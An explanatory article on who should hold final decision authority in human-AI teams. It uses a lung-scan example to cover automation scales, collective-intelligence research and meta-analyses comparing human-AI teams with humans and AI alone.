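# Who should have the final say in human-AI teams: human authority over algorithmic recommendations

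## What does it mean for a human to have the final say over an AI's recommendation?

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same decision or task. In its most familiar form, the adviser arrangement, the AI recommends and a person decides. Doctors receive suggested diagnoses this way, and similar systems assist lenders, courts and forecasters. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) defines the practice as one in which the AI supplies predictions or explanations and the human makes the final decision. Researchers have studied this arrangement far more than any alternative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the systems covered, the human decided after receiving the AI's input.

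Suppose a doctor opens a chest scan and the software suggests that a small spot in the left lung is probably cancer. The doctor can agree, disagree or order another test. She has the final say, or decision authority, if she has both the right and the practical power to decide what happens next, including by rejecting the recommendation. If her hospital lets her disagree but gives her only eight seconds per scan, she has the right but little practical power.

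Calling an AI an "adviser" suggests that a human has the final say. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers using a taxonomy from the psychology of human teams, in which advising means giving professional support without authority over the person who receives it. The word "team" is much less specific about authority, and the paper identifies five quite different kinds. Researchers have used the word for a person and an AI checking faces at the entrance to a restricted building, and for two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs from the air. A patient who hears that a "human-AI team" read her scan therefore learns almost nothing about who was in charge of the diagnosis.

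### Doing the work, deciding, and answering for it

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 28 reports in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied without pooling the results. An agentic system pursues a goal through several actions instead of returning a single answer. They separate task execution, decision authority and accountability, which people tend to conflate. Task execution is what the system does. Decision authority belongs to whoever may determine, approve, interrupt or enact a course of care. Accountability falls on whoever must explain the decision, investigate failures, notify the people affected and provide a remedy.

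In the scan example, the software might measure the spot, draft the report and prepare a biopsy request without having any authority over whether the biopsy goes ahead. People can also carry out much of a task without deciding any of it. In one of the reviewed studies, on patients with balance disorders, nurses read out AI-generated questions and typed in the patients' answers, while specialists who could not see the AI's output made the diagnoses.

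Another of the reviewed systems telephoned patients before medical procedures, making 1,606 calls to 1,431 people. A registered nurse had to review and sign off every call. El Arab and colleagues argue that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not by itself demonstrate authority. Whether the nurse has control depends on whether she has adequate information, time, competence and independence, can see what the system is doing, and can in practice interrupt, correct or stop it. A doctor who must sign a hundred AI-drafted scan reports in one morning, or who sees only the label "probably cancer" and never the image, fails to meet several of these conditions even though she signs the reports.

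Accountability is the least understood part. None of the 28 reports evaluated who investigates, who is held responsible, or who provides compensation after an AI error. El Arab and colleagues worry that nurses could remain accountable for outputs they lack the information or authority to control, but they call this a governance concern, not a finding. Only four of the reports covered live or prospectively assessed work with patients, so the review is much better evidence for the distinction itself than for how often hospitals get it wrong.

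Spotting an error does not confer authority either. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI, notes that a critic may identify a problem without having authority to stop the work. A junior radiologist is in that position if they notice that the software has mistaken a blood vessel for a tumour but can only add a comment to the file.

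### From human alone to full automation

Most of the ways a hospital could combine the doctor and the software fall into six arrangements, ordered roughly from most to least human influence over a single case.

| Arrangement | What happens to the scan | Who settles the single case |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The doctor reads it without software | The doctor |
| Adviser arrangement | The software suggests a diagnosis, and nothing happens until the doctor decides | The doctor |
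| Veto within a time limit | The software's diagnosis takes effect after ten minutes unless the doctor stops it | The doctor if she acts in time, otherwise the software |
| Deferral | The software reports some scans itself and passes the rest to the doctor | One or the other, depending on the scan |
| Aggregation | Doctor and software each give a probability of cancer, and a fixed formula combines them | No one; the formula produces the answer |
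| Full automation | The software reports every scan | The software |

In the adviser arrangement, the doctor may see the advice at once, after a delay, only after recording her own opinion, or only when she asks for it. Steyvers and Kumar discuss all of these as ways of changing how people use advice. The doctor keeps the authority in each version, since she still decides every case.

A time limit on the doctor's veto changes who has the final say, because it changes what happens when the doctor doesn't respond. If the doctor is called away, the patient waits when the software is only an adviser, but gets the software's diagnosis when the doctor has ten minutes to veto it.

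With deferral, the human's authority depends heavily on how the system picks the cases it passes on. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) describes a machine-learning approach called learning to defer, in which a model learns when to make a prediction itself and when to hand the decision to a human expert. The nursing review includes a similar system, in which an audio chatbot handled outpatient reception and a nurse stepped in when the system detected uncertainty. The researchers later identified 40 uncertain or potentially harmful responses, six of which the mechanism had missed. The nurse could overrule only the responses that reached her, which did not include those six.

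Aggregation fits the ordering worst. When the AI is an adviser, as Steyvers and Kumar point out, the decision-maker mentally combines its advice with their own judgment, whereas a statistical formula combines the two without anyone having to weigh them. But a formula could give the doctor's opinion nine-tenths of the weight, and she would then have more influence than if she had thirty seconds to veto the AI's recommendation.

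### Where the scale comes from

This way of grading control goes back to research on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that changes with the degree of automation. Its scale has ten levels. In the version that later papers usually reprint, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 it acts first, and the levels differ in whether the human is told, until at level 10 the computer ignores the human.

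Levels 4 and 5 are the adviser arrangement, and level 6 is the timed veto. Neither aggregation nor deferral has a level of its own, in deferral's case because it puts some scans at level 10 and others near the bottom of the scale.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single ladder of automation levels with four separate ones, for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. For the scan, these stages might be choosing which images to take, estimating the probability of cancer, recommending a biopsy and booking it. A hospital could automate the imaging and analysis almost completely and leave the decision to the doctor. She would then have the final say, but her choice would rest on images the software had selected and a probability it had estimated, which is a weaker position than the single ladder suggests. Parasuraman and colleagues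 also observed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new coordination demands.

The scales are now used well beyond the laboratory. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces their development from the 1978 scale through the 2000 model and cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that serves as a basis for regulation. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines the level of automation as the amount of control or authority an AI system has over a given task. It also reports criticisms that the scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of work, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The human-factors researchers Kaber and Endsley reply that the levels can change from moment to moment, that they give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, and that designers have to make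 these choices anyway. Their reply seems right as a defence of describing who controls what, but it is a weaker defence of reducing a system to one number, which the 2000 model had already moved away from.

Using a single number also implies that more automation must mean less human control, but the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a system can have high levels of both. For example, software could draft an entire scan report in seconds and still let the doctor correct any measurement and see the conclusion change.

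Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a scale that names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The middle level reverses the arrangement in which the AI advises the human. The agent leads, the user supplies expertise and preferences, and there may be no mechanism for the user to take over. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before every action. On this view, better software does not reduce the doctor's authority unless somebody chooses to reduce it.

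### Augmentation and synergy

Whether giving the doctor the final say "works" depends on what the doctor-AI team is compared with. Vaccaro and colleagues use two comparisons. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone, and synergy means that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Steyvers and Kumar, like many others, call synergy "complementarity".

In an invented example, a doctor and a software program classify the same 100 scans as cancer or no cancer. The doctor alone gets 80 right, and the software alone gets 90 right. When the software advises and the doctor decides, the team gets 86 right. This is augmentation, because the team gets six more right than the doctor alone, but it still gets four fewer right than the software alone.

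To see how this happens, suppose both are right on 74 scans and both wrong on 4. The software alone is right on 16, and the doctor alone is right on 6. When they agree, the doctor has no reason to change anything, so everything turns on the 22 disagreements. Say she accepts the software's answer on 14 of them, 10 times correctly and 4 times wrongly, and overrides it on the other 8, twice correctly and 6 times wrongly. The same result then follows from either starting point:

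- Team = doctor alone + good advice accepted − bad advice accepted = 80 + 10 − 4 = 86
- Team = software alone + correct overrides − wrong overrides = 90 + 2 − 6 = 86

Augmentation only requires the doctor to accept more good advice than bad, which is fairly easy when the adviser is better than she is, whereas synergy here requires her correct overrides to outnumber her wrong ones. If she resolved every disagreement correctly, the team would score 96, so synergy was possible. If she accepted every recommendation without looking, the team would score 90, and a study that compared it only with the unaided doctor would record a ten-point improvement even though she had contributed nothing. Steyvers and Kumar conclude that in such a case, ethical and legal considerations aside, it is unclear why a human should be involved at all.

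Many studies cannot detect the problem because they never test the AI by itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, gathered 1,955 comparisons between human-AI teams and unaided humans, but only 171 of them also included a measurement of the AI alone.

### Deciding cases and deciding rules

So far the doctor has exercised case-level authority, deciding one scan at a time. Her department could instead exercise rule-level authority by setting, auditing and changing rules for how the system treats scans in general. For example, it might let the software clear any scan with an estimated cancer probability below 1%, send everything else to a doctor, have two doctors re-read fifty cleared scans a week, and lower the threshold if they find a missed cancer. Steyvers and Kumar describe a workflow of this kind, in which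 people give up control over some individual problems but keep control over which types of problem the AI handles.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over a fighter aircraft's controls when it detects an imminent crash into terrain. The National Academies credit it with saving multiple lives but warn that it may make pilots complacent. When the system takes over, the software flies the aircraft because people other than the pilot decided earlier to allow it.

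Authority over the rules also depends on who can change them during use. Human-factors researchers call automation adaptable when the operator sets its level and adaptive when the system does. A doctor who can switch the software from clearing scans to advising on them has some authority over the rules. If the software makes that switch by itself, that authority belongs to whoever wrote the switching rule.

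Different people can therefore have the final say at different levels. The doctor may decide every scan she sees but have no influence over which scans she is shown. In Feng and colleagues' account, developers choose how autonomous an agent is. El Arab and colleagues want organisations to specify, before they introduce a system, who can approve its deployment, change the boundaries of its task and suspend it. These are rule-level powers, which a person does not gain by signing off on each case.

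Who decides more accurately and who is entitled to decide are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. Accuracy can be measured. In the invented example, the software is more accurate, and giving the doctor the final say results in four fewer correct diagnoses in every hundred. Entitlement depends on things like law, consent and who must answer to the patient, so greater accuracy does not by itself transfer it from the doctor to the software. But anyone who defends the doctor's authority on those grounds should be able to explain why it justifies losing those four correct diagnoses.

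## What does research on collective intelligence say about people and AI deciding together?

In the invented example of 100 scans, the doctor and the software together reached 86 correct diagnoses but could have reached 96. Researchers who study collective intelligence examine when several judgements together beat the best single one, and what gets in the way. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish two processes that people often confuse under that name. In the wisdom of crowds, people judge independently and somebody averages or counts their answers. In collective intelligence in the narrower sense, the members interact, divide up the work and adjust to one another. The adviser arrangement falls somewhere between the two, because the doctor sees the software's diagnosis but usually doesn't give the software her own.

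### Why an average can beat its best member

Suppose the spot on the lung has a true volume of 100 cubic millimetres. The doctor estimates 110 and the software 94. Their average is 102, which is closer to the truth than either estimate. A short identity explains why:

collective squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

The collective squared error is the squared distance between the average estimate and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the group's average. With these numbers:

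- The doctor's squared error is 10² = 100 and the software's is 6² = 36, so the average is 68.
- Each estimate lies 8 away from the average of 102, so diversity is 8² = 64.
- The collective squared error is 68 − 64 = 4, which matches the 2² that comes from comparing 102 with 100 directly.

The proof splits each member's error into the member's difference from the group's average plus the average's difference from the truth. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term. The cross terms cancel across the group because the members' differences from their average add up to zero.

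The identity therefore holds for any set of numbers, whether they come from people or software. Since diversity cannot be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' average squared error, though it can be larger than the best member's. Here the average beats the software as long as the doctor's estimate lies between 94 and 118, so she can be almost three times as far off as the software and still improve the result, provided she errs in the opposite direction.

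Shared errors remove the benefit. Suppose the doctor again says 110 and this time the software says 106. Each estimate is as far from the truth as before, but diversity falls from 64 to 4 and the collective squared error rises from 4 to 64. The average, 108, is now worse than the software's estimate alone. This could happen if both relied on a blurred image that made the spot look larger, or across a whole profession if everyone consulted the same software.

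The benefit also disappears when one member dominates. Suppose the doctor sees the software's 94 before making up her mind and settles on 95. Her own error falls from 10 to 5, but both her 95 and the new average of 94.5 are further from the true value of 100 than 102, the average of their independent estimates. Advice that improves a person's own estimate can therefore still make the pair less accurate. A doctor who ignores the software and records 110 also loses the benefit, because nothing offsets her error.

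Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish between information about an outcome that only one source provides, information that several sources provide redundantly, and information that emerges only from combining sources. One of their examples is deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance is a reason to walk, and one notices that the car has to come too only by combining the distance with the purpose of the trip. Members that are copies of one another, or closely synchronised, can supply only redundant information. Redundancy makes a system robust when one part fails. A doctor who always agrees with the software would be useful if it broke down, but she would not catch its mistakes.

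### Whether groups have a general ability

Most real teams discuss their decisions, which averaging does not require. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) used a method from intelligence testing to test whether such groups have an ability of their own. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise that pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. The researchers looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave puzzles, brainstorming, negotiations and moral decisions to 40 groups of three, and then to 152 groups of two to five, 699 people in all.

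Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in group scores, which is within the 30–50% range that *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) gives as usual for individuals. Members' own intelligence was only weakly related to their group's score. Groups scored higher when they included more women and when their members took turns speaking more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

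Riedl, Kim and colleagues later pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They again found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, and how a group collaborated predicted this factor better than its members' skill or the group's composition. If this also held for teams that include AI, a hospital might gain more from improving how doctor and software exchange information than from hiring a better doctor.

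Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six of the earlier samples and found that the collective intelligence factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected two artefacts. Some groups may have made little effort, which would lower their scores on every task and look like low ability. The nesting of individuals within groups may also have inflated the correlations. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misinterpreted the correlations and that the data did not support the suspected artefacts, though they agreed that the measures needed improvement.

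The replication record is a harder objection to the collective intelligence factor to answer. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed the field in *g versus c* and found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. Across 857 groups, the factor's correlation with performance on separate tasks was .26, or about 7% of the variation. In three studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (2016) found that the members' own intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, nearly the reverse of the original result.

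Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the groups' scores better than one. Equal turn-taking, skill at reading people's eyes and the share of women did not significantly predict how well a group did. The sample was small and even the two-factor model fitted poorly, so the study is weak evidence that there are exactly two factors. Their objection to the 2021 pooled analysis is stronger, because that analysis included only the original researchers' own studies, which used their own set of tests, and left out published work by others, most of which disagrees.

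Studies also disagree about whether a general factor of collective intelligence appears in groups that use text chat, which is how most people now work with an AI. LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* describes a study in which no such factor appeared among groups using a text-based tool, but Engel and colleagues found one in groups that typed. Some general ability probably exists, at least on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, but its size and causes remain unsettled. None of this work included an AI in the group, so the data don't show whether the findings apply to a doctor and her software.

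### An AI that passes on messages

Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, took that step partway. Groups are known to discuss what everybody already knows and neglect what only one member knows. To study this weakness, they recruited 145 people online, in 29 teams of five, to investigate an art theft. The question of who did it had five possible answers and six clues, which together made the answer obvious. Everyone received one clue in common, and each member privately received one of the other five.

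The teams had five minutes to chat by text. Westby and Riedl randomly varied who could message whom, so some people had four contacts and others only one. Each person then named a culprit, and 66.2% named the right one.

Afterwards the researchers ran the recorded chats through a simulation in which a software agent shadowed each person, with access to that person's clues and messages and nothing else. The agent modelled what its own person and each of their contacts believed:

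1. The researchers first coded each message by hand as a strong no, maybe no, maybe yes or strong yes for the suspects it mentioned.
2. For its own person, the agent kept a probability for each of the five suspects. These probabilities started from the person's clues and changed with every message the person sent.
3. For each contact, it kept a separate set of probabilities. All five suspects started out equally likely, and the set changed with every message from that contact.
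4. To reach an answer, the agent multiplied all the sets together, after raising each contact's probabilities to a power α between 0 and 1, and rescaled the result so that it added up to one.

At α = 0 the agent ignores the contacts, and at α = 1 it gives each contact as much weight as its own person. For example, if only two suspects remain, the first might have a probability of 60% based on the person's clues and 20% based on a contact's messages. With α = 0 the agent's estimate for the first suspect stays at 60%. With α = 1 the agent multiplies the two probabilities for each suspect, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the first and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the second. The estimate for the first suspect then drops to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%.

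The most accurate version of the agents got 77.2% of answers right, while people got 66.2% right from the same messages. Westby and Riedl had tuned the agents on these same teams, so the agents' figure would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. The comparison still indicates that people gave too little weight to ambiguous clues, including hints that a suspect was probably innocent. In the simulation that best matched people's answers, a "maybe yes" multiplied a suspect's likelihood by about 1.45, compared with 1.95 for the most accurate agents. People also did worse the more contacts they had, even though more contacts meant more clues, while the agents did best in the positions with the most contacts.

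In the last part of the study, the agents intervened. Each agent compared its own beliefs with those it had inferred for each contact, then searched the messages its person had sent or received for the one that would bring the contact's beliefs closest to its own, and passed that message on. If no message would narrow the gap, it sent nothing. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 82.1%. Passing on messages at random raised it to 79.0%, so choosing the message accounted for about three of the five percentage points gained.

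This gain was simulated. No person received the extra messages, and the 82.1% refers to the agents' answers. Real teams might gain less, because people who discount ambiguous clues could also discount forwarded ones, and the people with the most contacts were already struggling with the messages they had. The forwarding rule is also risky because it favours whatever brings a teammate closer to the agent's beliefs, so an agent that was wrong would spread its error and reduce the diversity the group depends on.

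The AI in this design only routes information, and each person still gives their own answer. But an agent that forwards the clue against one suspect and withholds the clue against another could steer five people without overruling any of them.

### Skill at working with an AI

The agents did well because they kept track of what others knew, and a similar skill seems to matter for people who use a chatbot. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI. They used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with the AI.

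Working well with the AI turned out to be a different ability from working well alone. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with the AI, but no better alone. Their attention to the AI's perspective also varied from moment to moment, and the quality of its replies varied with that attention.

In Riedl and Weidmann's study, working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and working with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Both models are now old. People with low solo ability gained the most, though those with high solo ability still performed better with AI. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measured them against people working alone, so the gains show only augmentation.

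Riedl and Rosas report that people working with the AI also improved on questions that the AI had failed by itself. This is better evidence of something beyond copying, because the AI had no right answer of its own to give them. The conversation must have contributed something, even if it only drew out knowledge that the person already had. The result does not establish that the pairs beat the AI overall. On questions the AI fails, a pair can only gain on it, but the pair can lose that lead on other questions by abandoning the AI's right answers.

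The result complicates the usual way of choosing who decides, because a hospital that gives the final say to its best unaided diagnostician may not have picked the person who works best with the software. How far this applies depends on the software. A chatbot user can rephrase, probe and supply context, while a doctor who receives only the label "probably cancer" has little chance to use any skill at working with AI.

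### Groups that consult an AI

A panel of doctors might treat an AI's recommendation differently from a doctor working alone. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues compared 22 students who each worked alone with an AI to groups of four who shared one. Everyone got the same 19 logic puzzles and first answered each one individually. The AI was a mock-up with prepared answers, 13 right and 6 wrong, and the first nine were all right to build trust. Some groups saw the AI's answer before they talked, while others agreed on an answer, saw the AI's, and then decided again.

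| Who decided | Final answers correct | Difference from the AI alone (68.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with the AI | 69.1% | +0.7 points |
| Groups that talked first | 75.0% | +6.6 points |
| Groups that saw the AI's answer first | 78.9% | +10.5 points |

Natali and colleagues found that groups were less prone than individuals to automation bias, measured as giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Groups and individuals were about equally likely to reject the AI's right answers. Groups that talked before seeing the AI's answer relied on it least. They were misled less often than groups that saw its answer at the start, but they also rejected more of its good advice. One plausible reason groups resisted the AI's wrong answers better is that, among four people, someone is more likely to have worked out the right answer and to object.

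The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions. None of the differences from the AI alone was statistically significant. The paper reports six groups, but its test statistics imply seven. The tests also count every puzzle as a separate observation, which makes the sample look larger than it is.

In the groups that talked first in Natali and colleagues' study, discussion cut errors from 38 to 32, and seeing the AI's answer, along with another minute of talk, cut them to 19. This comparison counts against the paper's conclusion that discussion with peers is still the most powerful aid to human performance.

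### Dividing reasoning, memory and attention

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, turn this research into a framework for designing teams. They divide a team's thinking into reasoning, memory and attention, and give people and AI different parts of each. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, provide some statistical support for this division. They reanalysed the 22 studies from the 2021 pooling and found these three components beneath the general factor. However, the objections to the original data also apply to the reanalysis, and Woolley is an author of both papers.

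| Function | The AI's part | People's part | With the lung scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Check consistency, bring out hidden assumptions, argue the other side | Set goals, weigh values, question the AI's output | The software flags a conclusion that does not fit the measurements, and the doctor works out why |
| Memory | Store and retrieve past cases, keep track of who knows what | Check sources, supply know-how that nobody has written down | The software finds an earlier scan, and the doctor knows that the old machine exaggerated sizes |
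| Attention | Monitor everything continuously, rank it by urgency | Take the ambiguous and unusual cases, change the priorities | The software moves an urgent scan up the queue, and the doctor looks into a shadow that fits no category |

Gonzalez and colleagues call their fourth element meta-coordination. It connects the other three and covers how the team divides work, how problems reach someone who can deal with them, and who has the right to make which decisions. They want people to design these arrangements and the AI to monitor whether the team follows them, which gives people authority over the rules.

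Gonzalez and colleagues also want people to approve consequential decisions case by case because, they argue, an AI has no moral agency and nobody can hold it responsible for harm. Their argument rests on accountability, and they offer no performance data to show that human approval makes decisions more accurate. The paper has no data of its own, and they acknowledge that much of the evidence they draw on comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes.

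A more capable AI could make false the framework's claims that people are better at improvising and at spotting what is unusual, but not its claim about responsibility, which does not depend on how capable the AI is. Even so, the framework does not require a person to decide every case. In its example of a bank, the AI analyses the data and scores the risk of each loan application, and human officers decide the borderline ones. This is closer to deferral than to the adviser arrangement.

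### Pooling information and settling disagreements

This literature gives good reasons to keep both the doctor and the software involved, because they may make different errors, use different information and detect different features of a scan. It gives much weaker reasons to let the doctor settle their disagreements. The diversity identity gives the same result if 110 and 94 are swapped between the doctor and the software.

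A doctor with the final say in effect chooses how much weight each estimate gets. Giving five-eighths of the weight to the software's 94 and three-eighths to her own 110 would produce the correct answer, 100, but she would have to know the answer already to choose those weights. Choosing new weights for each scan helps if she can tell when the software is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, a fixed formula for combining the two estimates might do better.

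A defender of human authority can fairly reply that a person can have the final say without dominating. A good chair hears everyone out and then decides, and some procedure has to end the discussion, especially when the options, such as operating or not operating, can't be averaged. But in that case the accuracy comes from hearing everyone out, and an AI that fully considered the doctor's opinion before deciding would have the same advantage.

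None of the experiments with an AI described here tested whether giving people the final say leads to better decisions. Such a test would have to keep the members and their information the same and change only who settles disagreements. Westby and Riedl's agents never overruled anyone, and the people working with chatbots or with the mock-up AI gave the final answer in every condition.

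## Do people who decide with AI advice do better than the AI alone?

People who decide with AI advice usually do no better than the AI alone. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the experiments that also measured the AI by itself, the team did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

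Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, which lets researchers average results from experiments that score diagnoses, essays and computer code on different scales. If the standard deviation is 10 points, g = 0.53 is a gain of 5.3 points and g = −0.35 is a loss of 3.5. But the average can give time saved the same weight as errors avoided.

The gain comes from 451 experiments and the loss from only 54, and those 54 may be unusual. For example, researchers have more reason to test the AI alone when they expect it to beat people, which would make the average loss look larger than it is across all tasks. When Vaccaro and colleagues dropped the eight experiments that fitted worst, the effect shrank to g = −0.20 but stayed clearly negative, so the loss doesn't depend on a few extreme results. The size of the gain is a little uncertain because smaller experiments reported larger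 gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

Comparing teams with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher is also slightly unfair to the teams. Suppose the doctor and the software would each get 85 scans in 100 right in the long run. On any particular 100 scans, one will score higher by luck, say 87 to 83, and the team then has to beat 87, even though a hospital choosing between them beforehand could only expect 85. This bias is largest when the two are about equally good and nearly vanishes when one is much better, so it can't explain large losses.

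### How AI agents carried out the review

Vaccaro and colleagues fixed the inclusion rules in advance and then left nearly all of the reviewing to a set of AI agents:

1. The researchers assembled 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews.
2. An agent followed citations backwards and forwards from every paper that qualified, which yielded 15,495 records.
3. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers.
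4. A reviewing agent read those papers in full, accepted 420, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and group sizes.

The process repeats on a schedule, so the figures will change as new papers appear.

The screening and reviewing agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, as did an auditing agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The auditor agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or group sizes. The full-text disagreements came from papers it could not open.

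If one paper in twenty contained an extraction error, a check of only 30 papers would miss every such paper about a fifth of the time. Models from different companies may also misread a paper in the same way. The result's match with one that people had already produced by hand is a better reason to trust it.

### Who was stronger alone

The earlier analysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the systems were older, non-generative AI, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap. Teams again did better than unaided people (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

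Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. With so few other systems for comparison, the analysis can't show how much of the loss came from giving people the final say.

The average also combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the team did better than either (g = 0.46, 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI alone was better, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54, −0.71 to −0.37).

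Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People working alone were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, but they beat the AI at classifying pictures of birds.

| | Fake reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with the AI | 69% | 90% |

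The AI's advice improved people's results by 14 points in the reviews task and 9 points in the bird task. People with advice did better than the AI alone only in the bird task, where they made 17 more correct overrides than wrong ones per 100 cases. In the reviews task, they made 4 more wrong overrides than correct ones per 100 cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this, but a rough calculation supports it. Suppose the person's errors and the AI's errors are unrelated:

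- **Fake reviews:** In 100 cases, both are right on about 40, only the AI on 33 and only the person on 15. A team score of 69 means that people settled 29 of those 48 disagreements correctly, or 60%. They would have settled 69% correctly by always siding with the AI.
- **Birds:** Both are right on about 59, only the AI on 14 and only the person on 22. A team score of 90 means that people settled 31 of those 36 disagreements correctly, or 86%. They would have settled 61% correctly by always keeping their own answer.

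These figures are approximate, because some cases are hard for both people and AI, so their errors probably overlap. But the figures suggest that the people in the bird task, besides having better answers of their own, were good at choosing between their answer and the AI's.

The split matters more as AI improves, because tasks move from the bird group, where people outperform the AI, to the fake-review group, where the AI outperforms people. In the 2026 data, the AI alone clearly beat people on decision tasks, which involve choosing among fixed options, but the two were closer on creation tasks such as writing. A hospital whose software overtakes its doctors should therefore expect the doctors to benefit more from the software's advice but to improve less on the software's own results.

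The type of task also mattered in 2024. Teams showed a loss on decision tasks (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain on creation tasks (g = 0.19), but the gain was estimated from only 34 comparisons and could easily be zero. One possible reason for the difference is that people can supply the idea for a text or an image and leave the routine work to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each do the whole task.

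Dividing the work may therefore help. In the lung-scan example, the software might measure the spot while the doctor takes the patient's history, instead of each producing a diagnosis. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. With more studies available, the 2026 analysis found that teams with some division of labour did better both against people alone (p = 0.005) and against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so the second result in particular could be due to chance.

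They also found that professionals and other participants gained more from AI than crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Teams outperformed unaided people by more when the AI explained its answers, a difference that had not appeared in 2024.

### Doctors with AI

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) is the newest randomised trial of doctors that also reports a score for the AI alone. It randomly assigned 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Participants could name up to three diagnoses. Those without AI included the right one in 37.2% of cases and those with AI in 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

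The clinicians lost most of the possible benefit by rejecting good advice. When they started with a wrong answer and GPT-5 had the right one, they corrected only 85 of 178 responses. Wrong suggestions changed only 1 of 69 initially right responses to a wrong one. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that whether doctors recognise a correct suggestion may now matter more than whether the model produces one.

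Before they saw any suggestions, clinicians in the trial's AI group got only 25.4% right, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. The AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. They also had less experience, with a median of 10 years compared with 15. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the AI's benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

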